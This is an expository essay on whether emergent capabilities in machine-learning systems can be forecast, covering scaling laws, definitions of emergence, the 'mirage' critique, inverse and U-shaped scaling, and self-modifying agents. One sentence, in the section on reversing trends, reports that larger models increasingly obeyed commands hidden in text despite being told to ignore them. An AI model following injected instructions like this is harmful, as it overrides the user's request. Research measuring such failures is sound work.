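# Can emergent behaviour be predicted when a system's structure and learning rule change together?

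## What is being forecast, and what changes together

Machine-learning systems acquire abilities that nobody programmed into them. A large language model is a neural network trained to predict the next word of a text, but it may also learn to translate, add three-digit numbers or write working programs. Its developers often discover these abilities only when they test the finished model. Researchers call an ability emergent when smaller or earlier systems lack it and larger or later ones have it, especially if it appears abruptly. They disagree about whether anyone could have predicted these abilities.

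Nearly all of the dispute concerns networks of fixed design, but some systems change their design as they run. Evolved networks can grow new connections while their learning procedure is also changing, and some software agents rewrite the code they use to rewrite themselves. Prediction may be harder for these systems. That could mean it is impossible in principle, takes more resources, is less certain, or works only for a shorter time ahead, and each of these claims needs separate evidence.

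### Parameters, structure and learning rule

Medvid, Valenia and Glybovets (2026), in *Activity-Dependent Plasticity in Morphogenetically-Grown Recurrent Networks*, grew small networks from an artificial genome and tested them on balancing a pole on a moving cart, a standard control task. One of the networks shown in the paper has seven neurons and 13 connections. Each neuron holds a number, called its activation, and passes it along its connections, each of which multiplies it by a weight. The weights are the network's parameters. The network's structure is which neurons feed which others, so two networks can have the same structure even if all their weights differ.

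The learning rule turns experience into changes of the weights. Medvid and colleagues use one that fits on a line:

Δwᵢⱼ = η·xᵢ·xⱼ − λ·wᵢⱼ

The weight between neurons i and j changes by the product of their activations times a learning rate η, minus a decay term, λ times the weight, that pulls the weight towards zero. If the activations are 0.5 and 0.8, the weight is 0.3, η is 0.05 and λ is 0.01, the rule adds 0.020 for the joint activity and subtracts 0.003 for decay, so the weight rises to 0.317. If the sign of η is flipped, the same activations lower the weight to 0.277. Both η and λ are settings of the rule, although many papers also call them parameters. The rule's effect also depends on the wiring, because it affects which neurons are active together.

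### Three ways a system can change

Write w for the parameters, S for the structure, R for the learning rule and dₜ for the data or experience that arrives at step t. In ordinary training only the parameters move:

wₜ₊₁ = R(wₜ, S, dₜ)

*Large Language Models and Emergence* (Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, 2025) discusses one such case, OthelloGPT, a transformer trained only on legal moves in the board game Othello. A transformer is the network design behind most language models. Training changed OthelloGPT's weights but not its design.

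Scaling brings in a designer, who enlarges the structure between training runs. Run k has structure Sₖ, and learning starts afresh each time:

wₜ₊₁ = R(wₜ, Sₖ, dₜ) during run k

Sₖ₊₁ = a larger version of Sₖ, by the designer's choice

For example, *Deriving Scaling Laws for OpenEuroLLM Models* (2026) describes a series of models from a European project to build open language models. The models differ in structure, but nothing that happens during a training run changes the structure of the model being trained.

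In coupled change the system's own state takes over the designer's part:

wₜ₊₁ = Rₜ(wₜ, Sₜ, dₜ)

Sₜ₊₁ = G(wₜ, Sₜ, Rₜ, dₜ)

Rₜ₊₁ = H(wₜ, Sₜ, Rₜ, dₜ)

S and R are coupled when the present wiring helps determine the next learning rule and the present rule helps determine the next wiring. If G depended only on S, and H only on R, both would still change, but a forecaster could treat each separately. In *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents*, Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025) combine these changes in one map, sₜ₊₁ = Φ(sₜ, dₜ) in the notation used here. Their state s contains the update rule, the architecture, the range of functions the learner can represent, the computing substrate and the component that approves edits. They point out that classical learning theory typically fixes these in advance and lets only the parameters adapt.

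Loops of this sort have a longer history outside machine learning. The review *Adaptive Coevolutionary Networks* (2007) separates the dynamics *of* networks, where the wiring changes, from the dynamics *on* networks, where the nodes change state, and calls a network "adaptive" only when a feedback loop joins the two. A later review, *Adaptive Dynamical Networks* (2023), describes such systems as much more challenging to study than static networks, though this does not imply a limit on prediction.

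Existing learning systems nearly satisfy the full set of equations. In *Evolving Self-Assembling Neural Networks* (Plantec, Pedersen and colleagues, 2024), every connection has a small internal state, which includes its weight. A learned function updates that state using the latest reward and the states of the two neurons the connection joins. Two more functions give the probability that a new connection forms and that an old one disappears. Weights and wiring therefore both change during a network's lifetime, which in some trials begins with no connections. The constants in these functions stay fixed during that lifetime. An evolutionary algorithm changes them between generations, favouring those whose networks earned more reward, so the wiring influences the learning rule only through selection.

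*Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a program in which different parts are fixed. A hyperagent calls a language model to perform tasks and to edit the program, including the part that proposes the edits. In each round the system picks a parent from an archive, the parent writes a modified copy, and an evaluator scores the copy before it joins the archive. The agent's structure is its code, tools and memory layout, and its learning rule is the procedure that turns past results into new edits. Both can change, and each can affect the other. The parameters, which are the weights of the underlying language model, stay fixed, as do the evaluator, the task data and, in the main experiments, the method of choosing parents. Zhang and colleagues say every implemented system has some fixed boundary like this, so a forecaster always has something constant to work from, though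 perhaps not much.

### Scaling laws

A scaling law is a fitted formula that relates a model's error to its size, its data or its computing power. A common form, which appears in *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026), is

L(N, D) = E + A/Nᵅ + B/Dᵝ

L is the loss, the model's error in predicting text it has not seen, N is the number of parameters and D is the amount of training data. Researchers estimate the five constants by fitting the curve to finished training runs. α is roughly 0.34 in two fits that *Active Budget Allocation for Efficient Scaling Law Estimation via Surrogate-Guided Pruning* (2026) compares, so ten times as many parameters shrink the middle term to a little under half its size and leave the other terms unchanged. E is the error that would remain even with an infinitely large model and infinite data, because natural text is partly unpredictable. The curve flattens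 as it approaches that level.

We have reason to trust a fit when it predicts runs that were not used to make it. The OpenEuroLLM researchers checked their laws this way against a model with 1.7 billion parameters. They also found that the simple form fits poorly when N or D is extreme, because it omits the interaction between them, so they fitted a variant with one more exponent.

Even a good fit predicts only the loss, and scores on particular tasks change less regularly. *Practical Scaling Laws* (2026) states that a fit holds only for one family of architectures, one distribution of training data and one training recipe, because the fitted constants depend on all three. In the symbols above, R must stay fixed and S may vary only along the line the designer has chosen. Coupled change violates both conditions by definition. This leaves open whether some other regularity could replace the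 one that fails.

### What "emergence" means

The usual definition for language models comes from Jason Wei and colleagues, who in 2022 called an ability emergent if larger models have it but smaller ones don't. The standard example is three-digit addition, for which Krakauer and colleagues quote accuracies of 1% for a model with six billion parameters, 8% for one with 13 billion, and 80% for one with 175 billion.

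Other authors use "emergent" to mean an ability for which nobody explicitly trained the model. Rogers and Luccioni (2023), in *Key Claims in LLM Research Have a Long Tail of Footnotes*, find that this definition combines two ideas. The first is that the training data contained nothing that could have taught the ability. They knew of no evidence for this, and of no method for tracing an output to all the text that might account for it. The second is that the data did contain relevant material but the developers were unaware of it. They note that training a language model would then be a very expensive way to find out what is on the web.

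In the oldest of these meanings, which comes from the study of complex systems, a property is emergent when a new and more compact description of the whole is enough to predict its behaviour. Fluid dynamics, for example, describes water by bulk quantities such as pressure and total mass, without referring to individual molecules. The property need not appear suddenly. OthelloGPT may be an example, because researchers found what looks like a representation of the board inside it, though nobody had scaled anything up. Krakauer and colleagues are cautious even about this example, because another study claimed that the supposed board model is a large bag of heuristics, and because the evidence that it causes the network's choice of moves is weak.

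They want to keep the meanings apart because each needs different evidence. A jump on a benchmark, a standard set of test questions, does not show that anything inside the network has reorganised. A computer program that fails until its last loop is written also goes from failure to success in one step, and nobody would call that emergence. Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025), in *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, agree that an abrupt rise in performance is neither necessary nor sufficient for emergence in the older sense.

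A further reason, which seems more important here, is that the meanings have opposite implications for forecasting. Wei defines an emergent ability as one that extrapolation from small models would miss. In complexity science, emergence makes prediction easier, which is why engineers can build bridges without quantum mechanics. Anyone who infers "unpredictable" directly from "emergent" has probably switched meanings. Krakauer and colleagues would reserve the word for cases with a demonstrated internal reorganisation, a standard that few reported abilities have met. From here on, "emergent capability" means an ability that is absent in smaller or earlier versions of a system and present in larger or later ones, often after an abrupt rise in performance, with nothing assumed about the cause.

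### Weak emergence and simulation

One philosophical account ties emergence to how much work prediction takes. Bedau (1997), in *Weak Emergence*, calls a large-scale property weakly emergent if one can derive it from the system's small-scale rules and external conditions, but only by simulation. Simulation differs from what Bedau calls, in *Downward Causation and the Autonomy of Weak Emergence*, a short-cut derivation, such as a formula that gives the state at any future time without computing the states in between. Later writers, including Gershenson (2022) in *Emergence in artificial life*, connect this idea with computational irreducibility.

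Bedau's main example is the Game of Life, a grid of cells that are either alive or dead. A dead cell comes alive if exactly three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a living cell survives only if it has two or three living neighbours. One five-cell pattern, the R pentomino, throws off debris and settles down after 1,103 steps. As far as anyone knew when Bedau wrote, the only way to find that out was to run the game.

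*Strengthening Weak Emergence* reports the objection that Bedau's notion concerns only what observers can know, not the pattern itself. Bedau had anticipated this. His definition depends on which derivations exist, whether or not anyone has found them, and even a calculator of unlimited speed would still have to simulate the system. But the definition is hard to apply. Bedau counts the R pentomino's eventual halt in growth as weakly emergent, which requires that no shortcut exist, but the only reason he gives is that nobody knows of one.

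Weak emergence also allows forecasts about populations. One can observe many random starting patterns, measure how often a given structure appears, and state the result as a probability. Bedau also describes a simulated population in which the rule of change itself evolves, because each foraging agent carries a gene for its own mutation rate. Earlier runs with fixed rates suggested that adaptation works best just below a transition, which lies between about one mutation in a thousand and one in a hundred. The researchers therefore expected evolving rates to drift down into that band, and they did. Working out the detailed history of each run still required simulation.

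Simulating a neural network's training run exactly means carrying out the run itself. A useful forecast therefore has to use a shortcut, and a scaling law is one candidate.

### Four targets for a forecast

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) treats emergence as a statement about a sequence of models and a specified observable. A forecast needs the same precision. For three-digit addition, a forecaster can predict whether any model in a series will be able to do it, when the ability will appear, or how strong it will be, and can be right about one of these but badly wrong about another. "When" can refer to model size, training step, date or number of self-edits. The strength also needs to be specified, because predicting 80% accuracy is different from predicting 99%.

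All three questions are about an ability that somebody has already named. Predicting which unnamed abilities will appear is a different problem, and extrapolating test scores cannot solve it. According to the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, nobody can predict capabilities that they did not think to measure.

The distinction changes how to read the evidence. According to Wei, researchers could extrapolate some abilities from models a thousand times smaller but could not extrapolate others from models half the size. Rogers and Luccioni reply that the comparison is uneven. The successful case was OpenAI's forecast for GPT-4, where the developers knew the target test in advance and had optimised their training for predictability. The failures came from BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests for which nobody had planned a forecast.

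### Four meanings of "unpredictable"

Some questions are undecidable, which means that no procedure can always answer them correctly in finite time. One example is whether a given Game of Life pattern will ever stabilise. Many individual patterns are still easy to predict, such as the square block of four cells, which never changes.

An answer may instead exist but take too much computation to find. If the R pentomino has no short cut, predicting how it ends up takes as much work as running it to the end. This also limits lead time, the interval between a forecast and the event.

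Chance is a separate obstacle to forecasting. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) reports that emergence at a fixed model size is random across training steps and across seeds, which are the random starting points of training runs. We then can't forecast a single run with certainty, but the odds across a set of runs may be stable. Bedau separates chance from the need for simulation by treating each accidental event as an external condition that the simulation receives as input.

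Finally, a behaviour may be unpredicted only because nobody has modelled it yet. Three-digit addition may be an example. CSET describes how researchers later scored the same models digit by digit, found smooth improvement, and could derive the jump in performance from it. However, they devised this measure only after the jump was known.

These cases look alike from outside because each produces a failed forecast, but they need different remedies. Faster computers help when a forecast requires too much computation, but not when the question is undecidable. When the outcome depends on chance, repeated runs can be used to estimate probabilities. Only a better theory or measurement can reveal an existing short cut that nobody has found. CSET describes emergence in deep learning as very difficult to predict, but explicitly not impossible.

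### The rival views

Wei and colleagues hold that some abilities cannot be predicted by extrapolating from smaller models. Their critics answer that many of the jumps in measured ability come from all-or-nothing scoring, and that partial-credit scores rise smoothly enough to predict. Others accept that the timing varies at random from run to run, and try to forecast an ability from its precursors, which are measurable internal changes that come before it and help cause it.

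Opinion is also divided on systems that alter their own design. Some hold that prediction becomes fundamentally harder once a system's state changes the rule by which it develops, because its past behaviour then reflects rules that may no longer apply. Others hold that the changing structure and rules still form one larger system, with more variables to track but no barrier to prediction that fixed networks do not already face.

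## The view that sudden capability gains cannot be extrapolated

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) gathered test results for language models of many sizes and looked for curves in which scores stay near chance up to some size, then rise well above chance. They found dozens. If such curves are common, a developer who tests only small models may learn very little about what a large one will do. The argument is about how far ahead and how reliably anyone can forecast the behaviour of networks with a fixed design. It does not prove that forecasting is impossible in principle.

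### The breakthrough tasks

Most of the examples come from BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks contributed by researchers. One task tests three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication. Others ask a model to unscramble the letters of a word or answer questions in Persian. Wei and colleagues compared OpenAI's GPT-3 with Google's LaMDA and PaLM and DeepMind's Gopher and Chinchilla. They measured scale mainly by training compute, the number of arithmetic operations that training takes.

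| Test | Near chance | Clearly above chance |
|---|---|---|
| BIG-Bench arithmetic, GPT-3 | below 13 billion parameters | 13 billion (2 × 10²² operations) |
| BIG-Bench arithmetic, LaMDA | below 68 billion | 68 billion (10²³) |
| MMLU, exam questions in 57 subjects (GPT-3, Gopher, Chinchilla) | up to about 10 billion (10²²) | 70 to 280 billion (3–5 × 10²³) |
| Word in Context, on the intended meaning of a word | GPT-3 with 175 billion, Chinchilla with 70 billion | PaLM with 540 billion (2.5 × 10²⁴) |

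Expert judgement also proved wrong on Word in Context. When GPT-3 failed the test at its largest size, its developers suspected the architecture or the training objective, and suggested building a model of similar size that reads text in both directions. PaLM, which was much bigger, later beat chance without that redesign.

Two of the researchers sorted all 210 BIG-Bench tasks by hand to see how common such jumps are. They listed 58 tasks as improving smoothly with scale, 25 as jumping with GPT-3 or LaMDA, and another 42 as jumping only with PaLM, so about a third of the tasks showed a jump. On 45 tasks no model beat chance, and the remaining 40 fitted none of these groups. Knowing a task's subject did not help much in guessing its group. Analogical reasoning had one of the highest shares of jumps, while arithmetic, the textbook case, had a fairly low one. Wei and colleagues consider the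 45 flat tasks prime candidates for future emergence, but no one can tell from the curves which will rise first, or when.

Some of the abruptness may come from gaps in the data. The Gopher models in the survey jump from 7.1 billion parameters to 280 billion, so a rise that looks vertical on the chart could have been gradual between those sizes. The threshold also varies between model families. On 14 tasks, PaLM with 62 billion parameters beat chance where GPT-3 with 175 billion and LaMDA with 137 billion did not, although it had used less compute than either. Better training data or details of the architecture may explain this, but nobody has run the expensive experiments that would separate them. Because the threshold depends on the task and on how the model is built, the size of the next model is not enough to predict it.

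Wei and colleagues considered whether all-or-nothing scoring produces the jumps, and thought it was at best an incomplete explanation. On six of the tasks, the model's loss was already improving while its score stayed near chance, but they saw no way to use the loss to predict the scale at which the score would jump.

### Smooth averages and abrupt parts

A model's overall loss can follow a simple formula while its abilities change suddenly. Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues (2022), in *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models*, explain that any one task is a tiny part of everything a model predicts, so performance on it can change quickly without disturbing the average. Suppose the answers to three-digit sums make up one in 100,000 of the words in the test text. If the model's loss on those words drops from 3 to 0.5, roughly the difference between guessing and knowing, its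 average loss drops by 0.000025. No scaling-law fit would register that, so the formula can be right about the average and still contain no information about arithmetic.

The other examples vary in strength. Gopher models with fewer than six billion parameters scored under 30% on MMLU, where guessing gives 25%, and the 280-billion-parameter model scored 60%. In a series of program-writing models from Google, the share of correct programs rose from 6% to 13% when the model doubled in size, after rising very little over the previous hundredfold increase. This example is weaker because most of the programs were still wrong, despite the sharp change in slope.

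Ganguli and colleagues compare forecasting a model's abilities to forecasting the weather, where seasonal averages are easier to predict than the temperature on a given day. The comparison is a good one, but it doesn't quite support the view that sudden gains cannot be extrapolated. Meteorologists forecast tomorrow's temperature by measuring the present state of the atmosphere and calculating forward from it. They couldn't do this from the seasonal average alone. Similarly, the loss curve may be the wrong input for forecasting a particular ability, and some other measurement of small models may be the right one.

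### How often the curves fail

The survey of 2022 picked out striking cases. For a rate, the main evidence is a meta-analysis by Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*. A downstream task is a test of a specific ability, as distinct from the prediction error that training reduces. They took 46 such tasks from an earlier study by Gadre and colleagues, who had trained transformers of different sizes on several collections of text, and asked how many tasks follow the relation that forecasters hope for:

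y = a·e^(c·x) + b

Here y is the score on the task, x is the validation loss (the loss on text held back from training), and a, b and c are fitted constants. If the relation holds, plotting y against e^(c·x) gives a straight line, which can be extended to losses that no model has yet reached. Tasks were considered predictable if their scores lay close to such a line, and 18 of the 46 tasks (39%) met that standard. The paper sets no numerical cut-off for closeness, so the count depends partly on judgement.

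The other 28 tasks lacked a good fit for different reasons. On some, scores fell as the loss improved. On others, they changed direction, scattered widely, or showed no trend. A last group, the breakthrough tasks, followed an S-shaped curve, which is hard to extend because its flat early part gives little indication of where the rise will begin. Only this group resembles the jumps that Wei and colleagues described, so the 61% of tasks without a good fit measures how often a straight line is the wrong model, not how often abilities appear suddenly.

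The trends were also fragile, because the choice of text used to measure validation loss can change the result. Lourie and colleagues compared models trained on two web collections, C4 and RedPajama. On HellaSwag, a common-sense test, both followed the same curve when loss was measured on C4, but C4 looked like a much better training set when loss was measured on computer code. On CoQA, which tests answering questions in a conversation, RedPajama came out ahead when loss was measured on C4, and C4 came out ahead when it was measured on code.

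They then compared ten tasks that also appeared in a second project, by Magnusson and colleagues. CommonsenseQA scores rose and fell as scale increased in the first project but followed a clean scaling law in the second. The two projects differed in architecture, prompts and the number of answer options per question. BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, showed a trend in the first project but not in the second, because the second project's models covered too narrow a range of losses to reveal one. The researchers made all of these changes between runs, so the study does not show what happens when a system redesigns itself.

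Lourie and colleagues limit their conclusion to current practice, and later work suggests that this practice causes some of the difficulty of extrapolating. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) trained models with 4 to 34 million parameters and varied the training settings, such as the learning rate. They could see no scaling law for the loss when they tried four combinations of settings per model size, but they obtained an accurate one with 256. Prediction was therefore possible but took many more training runs, and the result applies only to the loss.

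Researchers still disagree about whether loss determines ability. The same paper relies on earlier evidence that models with equal loss have equal abilities, even across architectures, as long as they learned from the same data. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) cites a study in which models with nearly identical loss differed substantially on downstream tasks. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) fits accuracy directly to the training budget, without using loss, and reports predictable scaling on several popular benchmarks. The 39% figure therefore applies to one method of extrapolating from small models to large ones, and other methods may do better.

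### Trends that reverse

A curve that points the wrong way is worse than a flat one, because people are more likely to base a confident forecast on it than on a curve that looks uninformative. *Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023) describes a public contest for tasks on which larger models do worse. Of the 99 submissions, 11 won prizes. *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (Wei, Kim and colleagues, 2022) reports later tests of those 11 tasks on four PaLM models, with 1, 8, 62 and 540 billion parameters.

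In one task, Redefine, the model must treat π as 462 and give its first digit. The right answer is 4. Accuracy on such questions fell with every increase in model size, from 71.5% to 64.7%, 56.7% and 44.1%, a pattern called inverse scaling. McKenzie and colleagues suggest that larger models rely more on what they have memorised, in this case that π starts with 3.

Hindsight Neglect is an example of U-shaped scaling. The prompt describes a series of bets and labels each as a good or bad decision. The good bets always win and the bad ones always lose. The final question describes a bet whose result goes against the odds, such as a foolish one that pays off, and asks whether taking it was right. Across four PaLM models of increasing size, accuracy was 46.7%, 20.0%, 44.8% and 88.3%. A forecaster with only the two smallest models would have predicted further decline and been badly wrong about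 the largest. A possible explanation, which Wei and colleagues call speculative, is that the smallest model can do nothing useful with the question, middle-sized models learn the shortcut of treating any winning bet as a good decision, and the largest can work out the odds.

As PaLM models grew, performance fell and then rose on six of the 11 tasks, kept falling on four and rose throughout on one. Performance can also rise and then fall. McKenzie and colleagues found that models became better at repeating or capitalising a sentence up to about 10²¹ operations, but after that they increasingly obeyed commands hidden in the sentence, despite being told to ignore them. So it is not safe to assume that even the direction of a trend among small models will continue in larger ones.

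The effect of scale also depends on the prompt. One worked example in the prompt made the Redefine curve nearly flat, between 64.8% and 69.1% at all four sizes. Hakim (2026), in *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models*, found that small models beat large ones on 7.7% of 1,485 ordinary benchmark problems, and that asking for short answers removed about two-thirds of the gap. He had selected those problems because the small models did better on them, so some of the gap would probably have closed under any new prompt. Changing the prompt does not always remove the gap. *On the Limits of Scale* (2026) examines 375 cases in which a larger model that handles both images and text did worse than a smaller one, and 96 of them persisted when the models reasoned step by step.

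### From failed curves to failed forecasts

This evidence supports the limited claim in Stanford HAI's *Examining Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2022) that the jump is not predictable "simply by extrapolating from the performance of smaller models". For the tasks in the 2022 survey, this is close to true by definition. To conclude that no forecast could have succeeded, one must also assume that small models contain no usable information about the jump beyond their scores. Researchers can test that assumption, and two recent papers suggest that it is false at least some of the time.

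In *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026), a group that includes all three researchers behind the 39% figure, trained a small neural network to predict accuracy instead of choosing a formula. The network learned the various shapes that accuracy curves take from the records of 144 training runs. After seeing the first fifth of a new run, it predicted the rest with an average error of 1.99 percentage points across 66 tasks. Standard S-shaped curves had an error of 3.56 points, even though the researchers gave them the true future loss. Hu and colleagues conclude that existing scaling laws fail because their formulas are restricted, and that these failures are not fundamental to the problem. However, the method works only once the first fifth of a run is complete, and the tasks were all classification tasks, in which a model picks from given answers.

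A stronger test comes from van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Hinted Scaling Laws*. They used GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and a series of models called Delphi. Unaided, these models stay at the noise floor until about 10²² operations, which is just the sort of curve that seems to defeat extrapolation. The researchers made the problems easier by degrees, for example by showing the model part of a worked solution, and found that even weak models then improved smoothly as the hints grew. They fitted one formula to scale and hints together:

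accuracy = max(F, L + (A − L)·σ(β₁C + β₂H + β₃))

C is the logarithm of training compute, H is the amount of help, and σ is an S-shaped function that runs from 0 to 1. F is the floor score before performance starts to rise, and L and A are the lower and upper limits of the S-curve. Because C and H enter the same sum, one unit of H has the same effect as β₂/β₁ units of C. A small model with hints therefore traces a part of the curve that a large model will reach without them, and setting H to zero gives the forecast for the large model.

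Van Adrichem and colleagues used only models trained with up to 10²⁰ operations to predict the unaided score of a model with a thousand times more compute. Their prediction was within 3 percentage points of the true score, 25.9%. An ordinary scaling law fitted to the same models missed by 13 points, and by 12 when they added models trained with up to 10²² operations. Across several model families and three benchmarks, hints cut the median error from 21 points to 4.3. The Delphi forecast covers only one target model, but one case is enough to refute the general claim that gains are unpredictable when earlier scores are flat.

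The method requires an existing test and, for each problem, help from either a worked solution or a stronger model. It does not work for abilities that nobody has named, which can still come as a surprise. Ganguli and colleagues tried language models as simple recommendation systems, a use that researchers had seldom studied, and were surprised that larger models did it better.

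## The view that better measurement makes capability gains predictable

Van Adrichem and colleagues could forecast a jump in mathematics scores because performance with hints improved steadily while the unaided score stayed flat. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo had already argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that many reported jumps are steady improvements hidden by the way researchers score answers. If they are right, many forecasts failed because researchers lacked a good measurement.

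### From steady improvement to a jump

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Its loss on a token is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the right one. Suppose that the average loss per token, ℓ, falls as a power law in the number of parameters N:

ℓ(N) = (c/N)ᵃ

Here c and a are positive constants. The probability of getting a token right is then about p = e^(−ℓ), which climbs smoothly towards 1 as the model grows. Now suppose that the test gives credit only when all L tokens of an answer are right, a rule called exact match. If each token is right or wrong independently of the others, then

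accuracy ≈ p^L = e^(−Lℓ)

For answers of ten tokens, the formula gives these values:

| Chance that a token is right (p) | Loss per token | Wrong tokens per answer | Exact-match accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 5 | 0.001 |
| 0.8 | 0.22 | 2 | 0.11 |
| 0.9 | 0.11 | 1 | 0.35 |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.60 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.90 |

As p rises from 0.5 to 0.8, the model corrects three of its five mistakes, but accuracy reaches only 11%. Correcting most of the remaining two raises accuracy to 90%. Someone who sees only the last column would think the model had suddenly learned the task.

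Small tests make the effect worse. At p = 0.5, about one answer in 1,000 is right, so a model will score exactly zero on a 100-question test nine times out of ten. Gaps between the tested model sizes, as in the Gopher series, also worsen the effect.

A forecaster who can measure ℓ in small models could also use the formula to calculate the model size at which accuracy will jump. Accuracy reaches 50% when Lℓ falls to 0.69, so longer answers need larger models. If a were 0.5, an answer ten times as long would need a model 100 times as large to reach the same accuracy.

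Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that tokens are not independent. Mistakes may cluster, for instance because one wrong digit in a sum makes the following digits wrong too. In the extreme case, if p = 0.9 and all the mistakes fall in the same tenth of the answers, accuracy would be 90% rather than 35%. The formula explains how a jump can arise, but the exact accuracy depends on how mistakes cluster.

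### What the reanalysis found

Schaeffer and colleagues tested the idea on four models from OpenAI's GPT-3 family, with 350 million to 175 billion parameters, using two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. When the answer had four or five digits, exact-match accuracy rose abruptly with model size. The researchers then scored the same outputs by token edit distance, the number of tokens one would have to add, delete or replace to correct the answer. By this measure, performance improved smoothly with size.

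They also generated more test questions and found that every model was right more often than chance. Accuracy fell roughly geometrically as answers got longer, as p^L predicts. This is good evidence for the mechanism, although four models are not many for judging whether a curve is smooth. Beating chance is also a weak test here, because a random five-digit guess is right about once in 90,000 tries.

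For other model families, "Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" had to rely on published BIG-Bench results. If a jump reflects a change in the model, it should appear under any reasonable score. But of 39 scores used in BIG-Bench, at most five showed possible jumps. In a hand-labelled list, over 92% of the jumps appeared under two scores, exact match and multiple-choice grade. Multiple-choice grade is 1 if the model gives its highest probability to the right option and 0 otherwise. Interpreting the 92% figure also requires knowing how many of the tasks use those two scores.

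Berti and colleagues question the test used to detect jumps. The test divides the full range of a model family's scores by the size of a typical step between neighbouring models. In their example, four models score 5%, 10%, 20% and 90%. The range is 85 points and the median step is 10, so the result is 8.5, below the threshold for emergence even though the last step is plainly a jump. The count of five may therefore be too low.

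In a further test, jumps in the performance of Google's LaMDA models disappeared when Schaeffer and colleagues replaced multiple-choice grade with the Brier score. This score adds up the squared differences between the probabilities a model gives to the options and the correct values, which are 1 for the right option and 0 for the rest, so a lower score is better. However, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) point out in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* that a better Brier score need not mean more knowledge. On a test with four options, each correct equally often, a model that always gives option A a probability of 100% averages 1.5. If it learns to give every option 25%, its score improves to 0.75, although it still knows nothing about the questions. The early improvement in a smooth Brier curve can therefore come from a model learning to spread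 its probabilities more evenly.

Schaeffer and colleagues also created jumps where nobody had reported any, in networks that process images. One set of networks compressed and reconstructed photographs, with an error that fell smoothly as the networks grew. When the researchers counted only how many reconstructions had an error below a chosen cut-off, the networks seemed to acquire the ability to reconstruct images suddenly. Transformers that classified handwritten characters showed a similar jump when they got credit only for classifying several images in a row correctly. These experiments show that a scoring rule is enough to produce a jump, but not that scoring rules produced the jumps reported in earlier work.

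The paper states that language models may still have emergent abilities. It adds that chance may account for some reported jumps, because about 220 tasks, 40 scores per task and ten model families give some 88,000 combinations to search. Schaeffer went further in Stanford HAI's *AI's Ostensible Emergent Abilities Are a Mirage* (2023), saying of artificial general intelligence that "if it emerges, we should be able to see it coming". The experiments do not support such a broad claim, because they all concern tasks that someone had already identified and could score.

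### Why multiple-choice scores stay hard to predict

A year later, *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) found that a smoother score is not always enough. The paper traced the calculation behind a multiple-choice score for five model families and twelve benchmarks. The calculation starts from the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the right answer, out of everything it could write. The next steps turn this into an ordinary probability and divide it by the total probability of the listed options. Accuracy then depends only on whether the right option has the largest share.

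At each step they measured how closely the result for each question followed training compute. On ARC Challenge, a set of science questions, about 90% of the questions had a correlation above 0.75 at first. Only 40% did after the division by the total probability of the listed options, and the final step to accuracy weakened the correlation further.

Multiple-choice scores are hard to predict because they also depend on how much probability a model gives each wrong answer. Suppose a model gives the right answer a probability of 0.4 on a question with four options. If the other three have 0.2 each, the model is correct, but if one of them has the whole 0.6, it is wrong. A model can even lose a mark when the right answer becomes ten times as probable. If a small model gives 0.02 to the right answer and 0.01 to the most probable wrong one, and a larger model gives them 0.2 and 0.3, only the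 small model gets the question right.

Shifts in the probabilities of wrong answers do not cancel out over many questions, because their effect depends on how close each wrong answer's probability already was to the right answer's. The Brier score depends on the same probabilities and did not restore predictability. This revises the 2023 argument, in which the Brier score was one of the smooth alternative metrics.

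Schaeffer and colleagues suggest forecasting the probability of every wrong option on every question. They found that the probabilities of right and wrong answers tend to rise together as compute grows, a pattern such a forecast could use. But for any given probability of the right answer, the probability of the wrong ones can vary by several orders of magnitude. Multiple-choice scores are therefore harder to predict, because a forecast needs many more estimates and remains less certain, but the analysis does not show that they are unpredictable in principle.

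### Predicting from loss instead of size

Forecasters can also predict capabilities from training loss, which is a better guide than model size. Du and colleagues trained more than 30 transformers, with 300 million to 32 billion parameters, on the same mixture of English and Chinese text and tested them on 12 tasks. When they plotted scores against training loss, models of all sizes fell on the same curve. A small model trained for a long time performed like a large one trained briefly if their losses were equal.

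Scores on eight of the tasks improved from the start. On the other four, which were school and professional exams and mathematics problems in the two languages, scores stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2 and then began to climb. Du and colleagues checked whether the scoring method caused this threshold on the exams by replacing accuracy with the probability of the right answer, and the threshold remained.

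This result explains how a smooth loss curve can produce a sudden ability at a particular model size. With the amount of data fixed, loss falls towards a floor E as ℓ = E + (N₀/N)^α, where N₀ and α are constants. If an ability appears once the loss is below a threshold η, the smallest model that has it is

N* = N₀·(η − E)^(−1/α)

The formula also shows why a good forecast of the threshold can still give a poor forecast of size. Suppose α is 0.34 and the threshold lies 0.5 above the floor. A forecaster who puts that gap at 0.45 overestimates the required size by 36%. If the true gap is only 0.15, underestimating it by the same 0.05 more than triples the size estimate.

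A greater difficulty is that nobody knows η until some model has crossed it. Du and colleagues conclude that extrapolating from models with higher loss cannot predict every ability of models with lower loss. Their threshold also applies only to their mixture of text and their tokenizer.

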